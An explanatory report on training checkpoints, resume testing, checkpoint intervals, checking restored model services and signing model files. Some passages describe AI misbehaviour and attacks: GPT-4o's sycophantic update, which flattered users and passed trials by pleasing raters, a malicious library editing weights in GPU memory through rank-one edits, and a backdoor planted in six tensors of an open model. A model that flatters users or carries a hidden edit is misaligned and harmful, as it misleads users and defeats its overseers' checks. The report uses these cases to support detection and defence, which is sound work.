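The loading program ignores any checkpoint without the commit file, so if a machine fails before step 5, the run goes back to the previous checkpoint. Borrill argues that there is no moment at which one can count on every machine having saved its state. This procedure doesn't need such a moment, because the machines have to agree on a training step but can finish writing at different times.

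Systems that recover from copies in memory need a similar rule. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a method for replacing failed machines during training. The method requires a complete set of shards and doesn't commit partial progress from a failed step. *Leto* (2026) describes a system that updates in chunks and keeps each chunk's old value until its update is finished, so a crash can spoil only the chunk in progress.

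### Resuming on a different number of processors

After a hardware failure, a team may have fewer processors than before. For a long time, this could make a good checkpoint unusable for further training. *Universal Checkpointing* (2024) reported that popular frameworks at the time gave users no easy way to resume with the model divided differently among processors. Newer systems divide the saved state again as they load it, which engineers call resharding. Resharding joins the pieces of a matrix and splits it in different places without changing any of its values.

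The data position is harder to divide. Each worker (a processor or group of processors that handles its own share of the data) reads text ahead and holds some of it in a buffer. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes a system that splits or merges these buffers when the number of workers changes. Otherwise, the resumed run could drop buffered text or train on the same text twice.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by putting all the training data into one fixed sequence of numbered blocks before assigning any of it to workers. With four workers, the first takes blocks 0, 4, 8 and so on, and with two, it takes blocks 0, 2, 4 and so on. Either way, the workers together process the same blocks at each step. To resume, the run needs the number of documents it has used from each source, the number of times it has gone through each source, the state of the random-number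 generator that chooses between sources, and any text left over from the last block.

The team also has to keep the total batch, the examples used for each update, at its old size. If the run resumes on half as many processors and each does the same amount of work as before, the batch is half as large, and the run reaches each point in its learning-rate schedule after seeing less data. To prevent this, each processor can work through twice as many examples before each update.

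Even then, the results will usually differ slightly, because computers round after each addition. If a machine keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice, one addition at a time, gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. Changing the number of processors usually changes the order in which gradients are added, which changes the last digits of the sum. Later updates can amplify the difference.

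Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, adds another complication because some machines generate attempts while others update the model. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such system, WeChat-YATT, which saves a record of the data it has consumed and can resume on a different number of processors.

### The resume test

A resume test compares two runs with the same starting state, settings and data. Run A trains without a break. Run B stops partway and continues from a checkpoint. A test of 1,000 steps might go like this:

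1. Train run A to step 1,000, recording the loss, learning rate and batch contents at every step, and the full state at several points.
2. Train run B to step 500, save a checkpoint, and record the state still in memory.
3. Kill run B's processes, start new ones and load the checkpoint.
4. Before training continues, compare the loaded state with the recorded one.
5. Train run B to step 1,000 and compare its losses, weights and optimizer state with run A's.

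Wen and colleagues found all five resume faults using step 4. They compare the state on every processor bit by bit. When loading a released model, they also fill every parameter with an invalid value first, so any parameter the loader skips is obvious. The same precaution would suit a resume test.

Step 5 is still necessary because step 4 covers only the items that the engineers thought to compare. If nobody listed the random-number state, nobody will notice that it's missing until the runs diverge. Run B also has to train for more than one step. It computes its first loss from the restored weights before the optimizer changes them, so missing optimizer moments can't affect the loss until the second step.

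Tests that restore a run inside the same process can mislead. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), which compares branches of training from the same checkpoint, warns that a restored branch can share memory with that checkpoint. Training one branch may then alter the checkpoint before the other reads it. Killing the processes and loading from disk avoids this and is closer to a real failure.

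In *CHECKMATE*, Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a resume test on a checkpointing system that copies the gradients as the machines exchange them, instead of copying the model from the training processors. Separate "shadow" servers use those gradients to make the same updates to their own copy of the model. The shadow copy is right only if the servers receive every gradient and repeat each update correctly.

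To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained ResNet152, an image-recognition model, twice for 500 iterations with the same random seed and settings. They left the first run uninterrupted, but in the second they halted training at every second iteration and restored the weights and optimizer state from the shadow server. The two loss curves overlapped completely. With about 250 restores in one run, even a small repeated error would have had many chances to build up. But they describe restoring only the weights and optimizer state, so the test is weak evidence about the data position or random-number state. It is also weak evidence about resuming on different hardware.

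In a separate experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the weights and optimizer state on the training machines with those on the shadow servers after each iteration, and found no differences up to the eighth decimal place. The agreement is close, but the bits could still differ. Near 0.01, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are only about 0.000000001 apart, so two weights could be several rounding steps apart and still pass. Adam's average squared gradients can be so small that their first eight decimal places are all zeros, so a large relative error in them could also pass. Comparing the difference with the size of the number is a better test for such values.

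### When to require identical bits

Engineers can normally require the loaded state to match the saved state bit for bit, because no training happens between saving and loading. This also holds when they load the state onto a different number of processors, as long as they reassemble the shards before comparing. An exception is a format that deliberately stores some values at lower precision.

For the training that follows, they should first check whether run A is reproducible. A fixed random seed isn't enough. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), runs with the same seed ended with different weights because the seed didn't control how processors carried out some gradient calculations. The study of training branches sensibly checked for this before measuring anything. It ran a control branch twice from early, middle and late checkpoints, and required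 identical weights, optimizer state and outputs.

If run A repeats exactly on the same hardware and software, run B should match it exactly too. Frameworks offer deterministic modes, but these slow training down. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports an overhead of 20–30% for PyTorch's general deterministic mode. For one of the paper's small models, replacing a single operation was enough to make training deterministic and added only about 1% overhead. A team can also turn on deterministic mode only for the resume test, but the test may then run slightly different code than production does.

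A training run that is deterministic on one machine won't necessarily produce the same bits on another. Donaghy and colleagues explain that different chips add numbers in different orders, round some combined operations differently and produce different random numbers from the same seed. They wrote their own mathematical operations, which are somewhat slower, to remove these differences so that outsiders could replay training steps and check where a model came from. A team using their system could require identical bits even after moving to different hardware, which most training systems can't offer.

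Where exact equality isn't possible, the team needs a tolerance. It can repeat run A several times, measure how far the repeats differ, and set the limit somewhat above that. Wen and colleagues do this when they compare gradients with a trusted calculation, setting the limit at four times the measured noise. The error was at most 3.44 times the noise without a known fault, and at least 4.35 times the noise when a known fault made a step fail. The limit separated the two groups only narrowly, and another system might need a different multiple.

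A fixed percentage is easier to use but can be far too loose. According to Wen and colleagues, NVIDIA's Megatron-Bridge software requires a resumed run to stay within 1% of the uninterrupted one. GLM-5.3-Flash's 3.7% difference would fail that test, but a fault that changed the loss by 0.4% would pass, even though it is 20 times the noise in the same experiment. To check whether a tolerance is strict enough, engineers can deliberately break run B, for example by erasing the optimizer moments, and confirm that it fails the test.

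Another method is to compare groups of runs. *DaiFu* (2025), which describes a crash-recovery system, reports repeating each crash case ten times and comparing the results statistically with those of runs that restarted from scratch. The system passed whenever the difference was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than a match within a tight tolerance, because with only ten runs, noise can easily hide a small but real difference.

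### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints slow training down, and infrequent ones lose more work when something fails. Let C be the time that each save holds up training, M the mean time between failures, and T the interval between saves. Saving takes up a fraction C/T of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval and loses T/2 of work. Since there is one failure in every M, this wastes a fraction T/(2M). The total loss is therefore:

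C/T + T/(2M)

This is smallest where its derivative, −C/T² + 1/(2M), equals zero. Solving for T gives:

T = √(2CM)

Young published this rule in 1974, in *A first order approximation to the optimum checkpoint interval*, and Daly (2006) later derived a similar result. With a 60-second save and a failure every three hours, the interval T between saves is √(2 × 60 × 10,800) = 1,138 seconds, or about 19 minutes. Saving and redoing lost work each take about 5.3% of the time. Halving or doubling the interval raises the total loss from 10.5% to 13.2%, so the interval doesn't need to be exact.

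The rule also helps explain the much shorter interval of 9.3 minutes implied by MLCommons' figures. With failures about three hours apart, that interval would be the best choice if each save delayed training by about 14 seconds.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies the formula to a real run on 60 machines. Each save took an estimated 18 seconds, and failures came 56.2 hours apart on average, which gives a best interval of about 45 minutes. The team saved every 133.5 minutes during the main part of training. By the formula, this wasted 2.2% of the time, compared with about 1.3% at the best interval. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on a trillion-parameter model, derives the same rule and reports a chosen interval of 48 minutes.

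Larger runs need more frequent saves. *SPARe* (2026) cites evidence that the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of processors, so four times as many processors would halve the best interval if the save time stayed the same. *SPARe* also points out that the rule suits runs in which lost work accounts for most of the wasted time. A different formula applies when most of that time goes to restarting.

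C includes only the time for which a save delays training. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) explains that a large system may take several minutes to write a checkpoint in the background while delaying training for only a few seconds. The formula should use those few seconds as C, but the checkpoint can't be used until the background write finishes, so a failure during the write sends the run back to the previous checkpoint.

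The rule also assumes that the newest checkpoint is usable. According to Wang's account of *SCOUT*, a hardware fault can corrupt a checkpoint's values while leaving its hash correct. The training itself can also reach a bad state. In the largest K2-Horizon run, which saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. When the team resumed from the newest checkpoint, at step 199,500, the restored run matched the original closely enough to fail too. Five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 failed within a few steps of it. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point. Later, the team resumed more than forty times from step 200,500 before going back to step 200,000 solved the problem.

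If errors are silent and a check at the end of each interval catches them, the run loses the whole interval instead of half. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) explains that this removes the 2 from the formula for the best interval. With C still at 60 seconds, now including the check, and an error every three hours, the best interval falls from 19 minutes to about 13.

Some errors are found long after they occur. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) shows that a system that keeps only a fixed number of checkpoints may by then have no good one left. Five checkpoints at 19-minute intervals go back about an hour and a half, so none of them predates an error found three hours after it occurred. Saving more often shortens that period unless the team also keeps more checkpoints. The K2-Horizon team deletes most of its old checkpoints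 but usually keeps one from every 5,000 steps for evaluation, and these could also serve as older restore points.

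## How is a restored serving system checked before users depend on it?

A team may restore the right weights and still have the wrong service, because the serving program, adapters, system prompt and other parts each have their own versions. For example, if the team combines last week's weights with last month's safety filter (a separate program or small model that screens requests and answers), every file may be intact, but nobody has tested that combination.

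Some restored components cause problems because they are out of date. An old retrieval index can return documents that the operator has since withdrawn. AI agents often keep notes between sessions, and a restored copy can be missing recent events. If an agent booked a flight at three o'clock and the team restores its memory from a noon backup, the agent may book the flight again.

### The order of the checks

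A sensible order puts the quick checks first:

1. Compare every deployed part with the approved manifest.
2. Send fixed prompts and compare the output probabilities with stored ones.
3. Rerun the safety and quality evaluations.
4. Send copies of real requests, or let in a small share of users.
5. Let in more users in stages, and go back if a measurement crosses a limit set beforehand.

When comparing the restored system with its manifest, the team should list what each server is running, because a few may have missed an update. The manifest should also include the hash of the file that the servers load. That file is often quantised, and a developer's signature on the full-precision weights doesn't cover it.

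It is safer to back up the quantised file itself, because making it again can be hard. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular collections of quantised models and found that none recorded everything an outsider would need to rebuild a file exactly. Even in four collections that disclosed their inputs, the published information wasn't enough to reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files. The missing details were a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the precision chosen for each part of the model. With these added, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five on another.

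### Why a correct copy can give different answers

Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software uses different routines for different batch sizes. As a result, the order of additions, which affects rounding, can change from one moment to the next.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested what has to stay the same for a model to repeat its results bit for bit. The GPU type, software versions, number format, batch size, and the way the model is split across GPUs all had to stay the same. The text of the other requests in the batch made no difference, and neither did swapping one GPU for another of the same type. The exceptions were some routines for integer-quantised models, which add the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finish. Major updates to the mathematical libraries changed the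 model's internal values by 1–5%.

A team that has recorded all of these conditions can rebuild them on one server and require its output to match the original bit for bit. Recording the batch size adds only one number per step. But a restored service often runs on newer software or different GPUs, in which case even a correct copy will give slightly different probabilities.

These small differences sometimes change the text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *MarginGate* (2026) found that batching rarely changed which token a model chose, and that the changes occurred where the leading tokens were nearly tied. But one changed token can change the rest of an answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by He and Thinking Machines Lab that ran the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

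Comparing answers word for word would therefore reject many good restores. The team can instead run a stored answer through the restored model and compare each token's probability. The text stays fixed, so an early difference can't change the text that follows.

### Telling a changed model from noise

Even a single token can reveal a changed model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, designed a test for customers who want to know whether a provider has changed a model. It can be adapted to a restore:

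1. While the service is working properly, send the prompt "x" ten times. Store the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest first tokens.
2. Do the same after the restore.
3. For each token, average the ten values in each set and take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences over all tokens is the test statistic, S.
4. Mix the 20 responses, divide them at random into two sets of ten and compute S again. Repeat this many times.
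5. Find the share of random divisions that give an S at least as large as the real one. If this share, the p-value, is very small, the two sets probably came from systems that behave differently.

Suppose the original service gave two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the restored one gives them 58% and 42%. The logarithms differ by 0.034 and 0.049, so S is about 0.041. Many random divisions will give an S that large if the values normally vary by 0.1 from one request to the next, but almost none will if they vary by only 0.001.

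Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered versions of five models. It could reliably detect the removal of one weight in 1,024, while a test of 100 algebra questions could do so only when at least one in 16 was removed. Over all the alterations, the method did only slightly better, scoring 0.915 against 0.878 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with overlapping margins of error. But testing every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

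Lightly trained adapters were hard for every method to detect. A restored service with a slightly wrong adapter revision might therefore pass, so the manifest comparison is the more important check for adapters.

The p-value separates random variation from a lasting difference, but new GPUs can cause a lasting difference just as a changed model can. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 public model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They couldn't tell whether the model or the equipment had changed, and none of the providers they asked confirmed a change.

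Karvonen and colleagues allow for such harmless differences by setting the limit from runs of the correct model on several acceptable combinations of GPU and software. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total, and the test relies on this. A trusted copy of the model that starts from the same random seed gets the same noise, so it should nearly always choose the same token. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched. When the choices differ, the test records how far the service's token falls behind the trusted copy's choice and averages these gaps over many tokens.

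The test identified 4-bit quantised models almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Lower precision in the cache that holds the model's earlier calculations was harder to detect, typically requiring 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Accepting more kinds of hardware made the test less sensitive. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled one model's results from two generations of GPU, they could no longer reliably use the average gap to detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 (temperature controls how randomly tokens are chosen). A few thousand tokens were enough to detect this change when the service and the trusted copy used the same GPU type and software. A team can keep its limit tight by storing separate reference results for each type of hardware it might restore onto.

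They also found that one widely used program for running models produced gaps about as large as those from the lower-precision cache. They left it out of the main pool, although it was running the correct model. A team setting a limit for a restore must likewise judge how much difference its users should accept.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for customers who can see only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which the top two tokens are almost tied. At temperature T, a gap of g between two tokens' scores makes the higher-scoring token e^(g/T) times as likely as the other. If a change to the model turns an exact tie into a gap of 0.05, the favoured token's probability rises to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.3% at 0.01. At low temperature, a few short answers can therefore reveal the change. Harmless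 rounding also matters most at near-ties, so a customer who sees a difference should ask the provider about its cause before concluding that the restore failed.

### What evaluations and trials have missed

The team can't tell from small changes in output whether a service is still good enough to use, so it also needs evaluations and trials with users. Companies have published more about faulty updates than about faulty restores, but similar checks apply to both.

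In April 2025, OpenAI returned ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o because an update had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its evaluations had looked generally good before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch.

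The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because its results depended partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update's training had also rewarded answers that did well on such ratings. A model trained to please users could therefore do well in the trial.

OpenAI began rolling out a GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the model's sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model. It still had that model and knew which version it wanted, but switching the service over without causing new problems took about 24 hours, so some users had the faulty version for up to five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. A recovery-time target for a service of that size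 should include the time needed to switch models safely.

Anthropic's 2025 postmortem covers three overlapping faults, including the routing error that sent some requests to servers set up for long contexts:

| Fault | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same user | August 5 to September 4, when the fix began; the rollout to Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud finished by September 16 |
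| Wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code | August 25 to 28 for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; to September 2 for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault in choosing tokens | The likeliest token sometimes disappeared from consideration | From August 25 or 26 to September 4 for Haiku 3.5; probably to September 12 for Opus 3 |

The problem with Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours, according to a status notice that Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Anthropic closed the whole incident on September 17, according to its *Model output quality* (2025).

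Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and releases to small groups. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users' complaints eventually led the company to find them, but the complaints in early August looked like normal variation in feedback. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to load balancing.

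Spot checks can miss such faults, and the formula for a run of successful restores also gives the probability of that. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, 100 independent requests had a 0.992^100, or about 45%, chance of all avoiding the wrong servers. An engineer would need to send 373 requests for a 95% chance of reaching one, and would still have to notice that the answer was worse.

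Small drops in quality also need large evaluations. Suppose a working service solves a fraction p₁ of the test tasks and a restored one solves p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each service needs roughly this many independent tasks:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Reliably detecting a drop from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 tasks per service. With 200 tasks each, the standard error of the difference would be about four percentage points, which is larger than the drop. Giving both services the same tasks and comparing the results task by task can reduce the number needed.

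The compiler fault would also have been hard to find with fixed prompts, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Reference tests should therefore run under normal load with the production settings.

The checks should also cover the final choice of a token. If the software records probabilities before that step, the probabilities can match the stored ones perfectly while the service chooses the wrong tokens. Karvonen and colleagues' method can catch this because it compares the chosen tokens. They simulated a fault in which the software ignored the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the top few. The test detected the fault on a model with 8 billion parameters. On a larger model with mixed hardware,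 the average gap missed the mildest version of the fault, but giving more weight to rare, large gaps made it detectable.

A restore could also bring back an old fault. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a related problem in choosing tokens. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the compiler fault. Restoring serving code from before a workaround was added could also expose a fault, even if all the weights are correct.

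The 2026 problems with Claude Code lasted for similar periods. The lower default for reasoning effort lasted from March 4 to April 7, the bug that discarded earlier reasoning from March 26 to April 10, and the instruction to be brief from April 16 to 20. Anthropic reports that human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by its own staff all failed to catch the reasoning bug. The bug affected only sessions idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions staff used for testing. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

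InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were using different builds from the public. It also reports an outside audit of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo, who found that Claude had moved from researching first towards editing first. The model's API was unaffected, so tests that sent fixed prompts directly to the model would have passed throughout. A restore test should send some prompts through the public product and use some to continue old conversations.

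### Letting users back in

Before opening a restored service to users, a team can send it copies of real requests without showing users its answers. The team has to keep agents' tools disconnected during this test, as in a drill. After a total outage there is no live traffic to copy, so the team may have to replay stored requests, if its privacy rules allow that, or have its own staff use the service first.

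The operator might then let in 1% of users, followed by 10%, 50% and everyone. For each stage it should decide in advance what would stop the rollout, such as an error rate twice the normal level, a failed safety test or a set number of complaints per thousand users. It also has to decide what to fall back to. During an update the old service is usually still available, but after a disaster the only alternatives may be a smaller model or closing the service again.

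Each stage has to last long enough for problems to appear. OpenAI needed about two days of full use to recognise the sycophancy, so a one-hour stage would probably have missed it. After the 2026 faults, Anthropic promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable. It would help a team trace complaints to a cause if it recorded which server and which version of each part answered each request.

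### Changes in memory after loading

A server that checks a model file's hash does so before or during loading. It then answers users from a copy in GPU memory, and changes to that copy don't affect the file.

In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) demonstrate an attack of this kind on a small model, using a handful of questions. A malicious Python library altered the weights in GPU memory when the program prepared the model to answer. The model then gave an answer with a completely different meaning to the same question, although the file on disk hadn't changed. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells software for detecting such attacks. They present the company's sensor, which traces GPU operations to the code that started them, as a way to detect the attack. They describe detecting the changed weights themselves as ongoing research.

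The attack uses rank-one model editing, which replaces one matrix W in the model with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are columns of numbers. For an input x, the matrix's output changes by u multiplied by v·x, a number that measures how closely x lines up with v. An attacker can choose v so that this number is large for one topic and close to zero for most others. The model's answers to fixed prompts about other topics may then barely change. Restarting the server wouldn't help in the demonstration, because the library would make the same edit each time.

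Runtime re-hashing means computing a hash of the weights in memory at intervals while the service runs. The team usually can't compare this with the file's hash, because the server may split or convert the weights as it loads them. Instead, the team needs a reference hash from a clean machine with the same software and layout. A reference taken from an infected server after start-up would already reflect the attacker's edit. Re-hashing can reveal a lasting change to the weights, but malicious code with enough access could report a false hash or briefly restore the original weights. Re-hashing also misses changes to the program that don't alter the weights.

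Hardware attestation makes false reports harder to produce. Liu and Tsai describe hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Someone outside the server can compare that statement with a list of approved software. The demonstrated attack would still pass if the statement covered only the main program and the model file. Covering every library should expose the malicious one, unless the team had approved it by mistake. A statement made at start-up also can't show what an attacker does later through a flaw in approved software. Running the re-hashing program under attestation would close some of that gap, but there is little public evidence of how well either method works in large model services.

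## How is it shown that stored files have not changed, on loading and after years?

A team that restores a two-year-old checkpoint has to know whether its bytes are still the ones the training run saved. The team can find out by hashing the files again and comparing the results with the hashes recorded when they were saved, provided nobody has tampered with those records. Each hash from SHA-256, a widely used hash function, is only 32 bytes long, so the team only has to protect a small list of hashes to be able to detect changes in terabytes of weights.

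### From hashes to a signed manifest

For a checkpoint made up of hundreds of files, the procedure might be:

1. Hash each file while the original data is still in memory, so that the hash doesn't simply record damage from a bad write.
2. List every file's name, size and hash in a manifest, along with the name of the run and the training step.
3. Sign the manifest with a private key kept off the storage system.
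4. Put a second copy of the signed manifest where anyone who can alter the checkpoint can't alter it.
5. Before loading, check the signature, recompute every hash, and refuse the checkpoint if a file is missing, altered or not on the list.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends one signature over the whole list of file hashes. If each file had its own signature, someone could combine last year's tokenizer with this year's weights and every signature would still be valid. The list also needs a fixed order and layout, because the same entries in a different order would produce a different hash.

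The second copy of the manifest guards against attacks that don't involve forging a signature. An intruder with write access could replace today's checkpoint, including its manifest, with last month's, and the old signature would still pass. If the loading program takes its public key from the same folder, the intruder could also alter the weights, sign them with a new key and leave the matching public key beside them. The loading program therefore has to get the key or identity it should trust, and a record of which snapshot to expect, from elsewhere. It also has to reject unsigned checkpoints, or the intruder could delete the signature.

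Files that aren't on the list, such as a second set of weights in another format, matter because a loading program might pick one up. The check has to finish before loading starts because files in some formats, including Python's pickle, can run code as they load.

CoSAI advises developers to sign models as early as possible and verify them as close as possible to use. A signature made at publication doesn't reveal whether an insider altered the model between the end of training and publication. Someone could also alter a file after it is checked but before it is loaded. A program can guard against this by hashing the bytes as it reads them and using those same bytes rather than reading the file from disk again.

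Datasets need the same protection, but they change more often. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from the US, Britain and New Zealand recommend signing the original data and having whoever revises it sign the revision. They want a training run to check the database's certificate when it opens the data, and to stop for a full audit if the check fails. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so the pictures can change while the list stays the same. For these, they recommend recording a hash for every item and discarding any download that doesn't match.

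### The OpenSSF format and Sigstore's log

A manifest is easier for outsiders to check if developers agree on its format. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and other engineers from Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA describe one such format, which they developed through the Open Source Security Foundation. They say OMS works with any model format and doesn't require repackaging the model, because the list of hashes and its signature go in a separate file. The signer can use an ordinary private key, a certificate from the company's own system, or a service called Sigstore.

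Ordinary signing keys often stay in use for years, and anyone who copies one can sign altered models until somebody notices. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how a training system can instead prove its identity to a certificate authority and receive a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The certificate and signature then go into a transparency log, to which Sigstore adds entries without removing old ones. A proof that the entry is in the log is distributed with the model, so users can still verify the signature years after the certificate has expired.

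Sigstore presents the log as a defence against a rogue insider who tries to release a model in the company's name. The insider might still sign one, but the signature would appear in the public log. This helps only if someone at the company watches the log and knows which entries to expect.

A public log suits released models better than training checkpoints, because competitors could see from it when a company saves its work. OMS also allows private Sigstore services, but the company's own administrators might be able to rewrite a private log, so it would be wise to regularly send a fingerprint of the log to someone outside the company.

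The clearest public case of adoption is NVIDIA, which has signed all of its own models in its NGC Catalog with OMS since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. NVIDIA signs the models just before publication, so the signature doesn't cover earlier changes. It also tells users to download the public certificate from the same service as the models. Someone who took over that service could replace both, so a careful user would keep the first certificate and investigate if it ever changed.

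IBM signs its Granite language models through Sigstore, but still calls the feature experimental. Users who verify a model must name the IBM account they expect as the signer, because otherwise a valid signature from anyone would pass.

Maruseac and colleagues also thank contributors at Intel, Meta, Microsoft and Red Hat, but a company that contributes to a format doesn't necessarily sign its models with it. Even less is public about whether developers sign the checkpoints they keep for recovery.

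### What a manifest check found in an altered model

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, tried a signed manifest on a model in which they had planted a backdoor. They changed six tensors (arrays of numbers) in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The six tensors hold 32.8 million parameters, or 0.019% of the model, and control how it uses a large built-in table of learned values. The attack left the table and the main network unchanged, so a check of only those two parts would have found nothing wrong.

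The verifier first confirms the publisher's signature on the manifest, then recomputes the hashes and rejects any file that is missing, extra or modified. It accepted the original model and rejected the altered one, flagging exactly the six changed tensors. One hash per file would have shown only which files had changed, so identifying the tensors requires finer hashes. These add little overhead, and engineers can use them after a failed check to identify what to restore.

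The result doesn't depend on how well the attackers hid the backdoor, because any change gives a different hash. A single flipped bit in one of those tensors would have triggered the same alarm. The test does show that the verifier covers the parts of the model where this attack takes place, which a carelessly written manifest might omit.

Fogel and colleagues state that the verifier can't detect a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it, a compromise of the signing or build systems, or a change made in memory after the check. If the attacker had altered the same six tensors on the publisher's build server before signing, the manifest would have listed the altered hashes and the verifier would have accepted the model.

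### Different labels on identical weights

Hashes can also expose a faulty archive that has no trustworthy manifest. Pythia is a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released with checkpoints from throughout training, so that others could study how models learn. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared six sizes of Pythia at eight points between steps 1,000 and 143,000. Before using any checkpoint, Xun's software hashed its weights and required the hash to differ from those of every other step of the same model.

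The version with 2.8 billion parameters failed the check because files labelled as different training steps in a widely copied release held identical weights. Xun also cites a report to EleutherAI in March 2026 that the weights were the same from step 0 to step 6,300. A study of early learning that used those files would have wrongly concluded that the model learned nothing for thousands of steps. Xun switched to a revision that passed the check and discarded the manifests made from the bad files.

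Checking file sizes couldn't have caught this, because every checkpoint of a model has the same number of weights. At two bytes each, 2.8 billion weights take up about 5.6 gigabytes whether the model has trained for one step or a hundred thousand. The files also loaded normally because they were valid. Even a check against a signed manifest would have passed if somebody had made the manifest after the mix-up. Xun's test worked without a trusted original because it relied only on the fact that thousands of steps of training change the weights.

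Hugging Face, which hosts the models, stores a small pointer file containing a SHA-256 hash of the Pythia-2.8B weights. If every saved training step has such a file, anyone could have looked for duplicates by comparing hashes, without downloading any weights.

A developer could run the same test on its own archive after every save, allowing for a few expected matches. The tokenizer, the configuration and any layers frozen during training should be identical from one step to the next, and two runs that start from the same random seed may legitimately share their first checkpoint. The test should also hash the weights themselves, as Xun's did, because the same weights in two file formats usually give different file hashes.

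Comparing steps within one model doesn't find every mix-up. Xun reports that some of the bad files also matched the same step of a sister model, which was supposed to have been trained on deduplicated data. Only a comparison between the two models would reveal those matches. And if someone swapped the labels for steps 1,000 and 2,000, the hashes would still all differ, so the test would pass.

A hash also cannot show which of two labels is right. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes a series of training experiments to find out what data the sister model was trained on. The most likely answer was the ordinary data, contrary to the model's name. A manifest signed when the checkpoint was saved, listing the run, step and dataset, would have made much of this work unnecessary.

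### Checking one piece of a large checkpoint

A single hash of a 5.67-terabyte checkpoint is of no use to a machine that has loaded only part of it. A Merkle tree solves this problem. Take four pieces of data, A to D, and a hash function H:

- Hash each piece, which gives a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C) and d = H(D).
- Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives e = H(a, b) and f = H(c, d).
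- Hash the last pair, which gives the root, r = H(e, f).

The developer signs only the root, r. To check piece C, an engineer needs C itself, the two hashes d and e, and the signed root. The engineer computes c from C, combines it with d to get f, and combines e with f. If the result equals r, piece C is unchanged. To make an altered C pass, someone would have to find different data that leads to the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256. Real designs mark the hashes of pieces differently from the hashes of pairs, so nobody can pass off two joined hashes as a piece of data.

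Each extra level doubles the number of pieces a tree can hold. The checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model splits into roughly 85,000 pieces of 64 mebibytes (about 67 megabytes) each. A tree with 16 levels can hold only 65,536 pieces, but one with 17 levels can hold 131,072, so 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, are enough to link any piece to the root.

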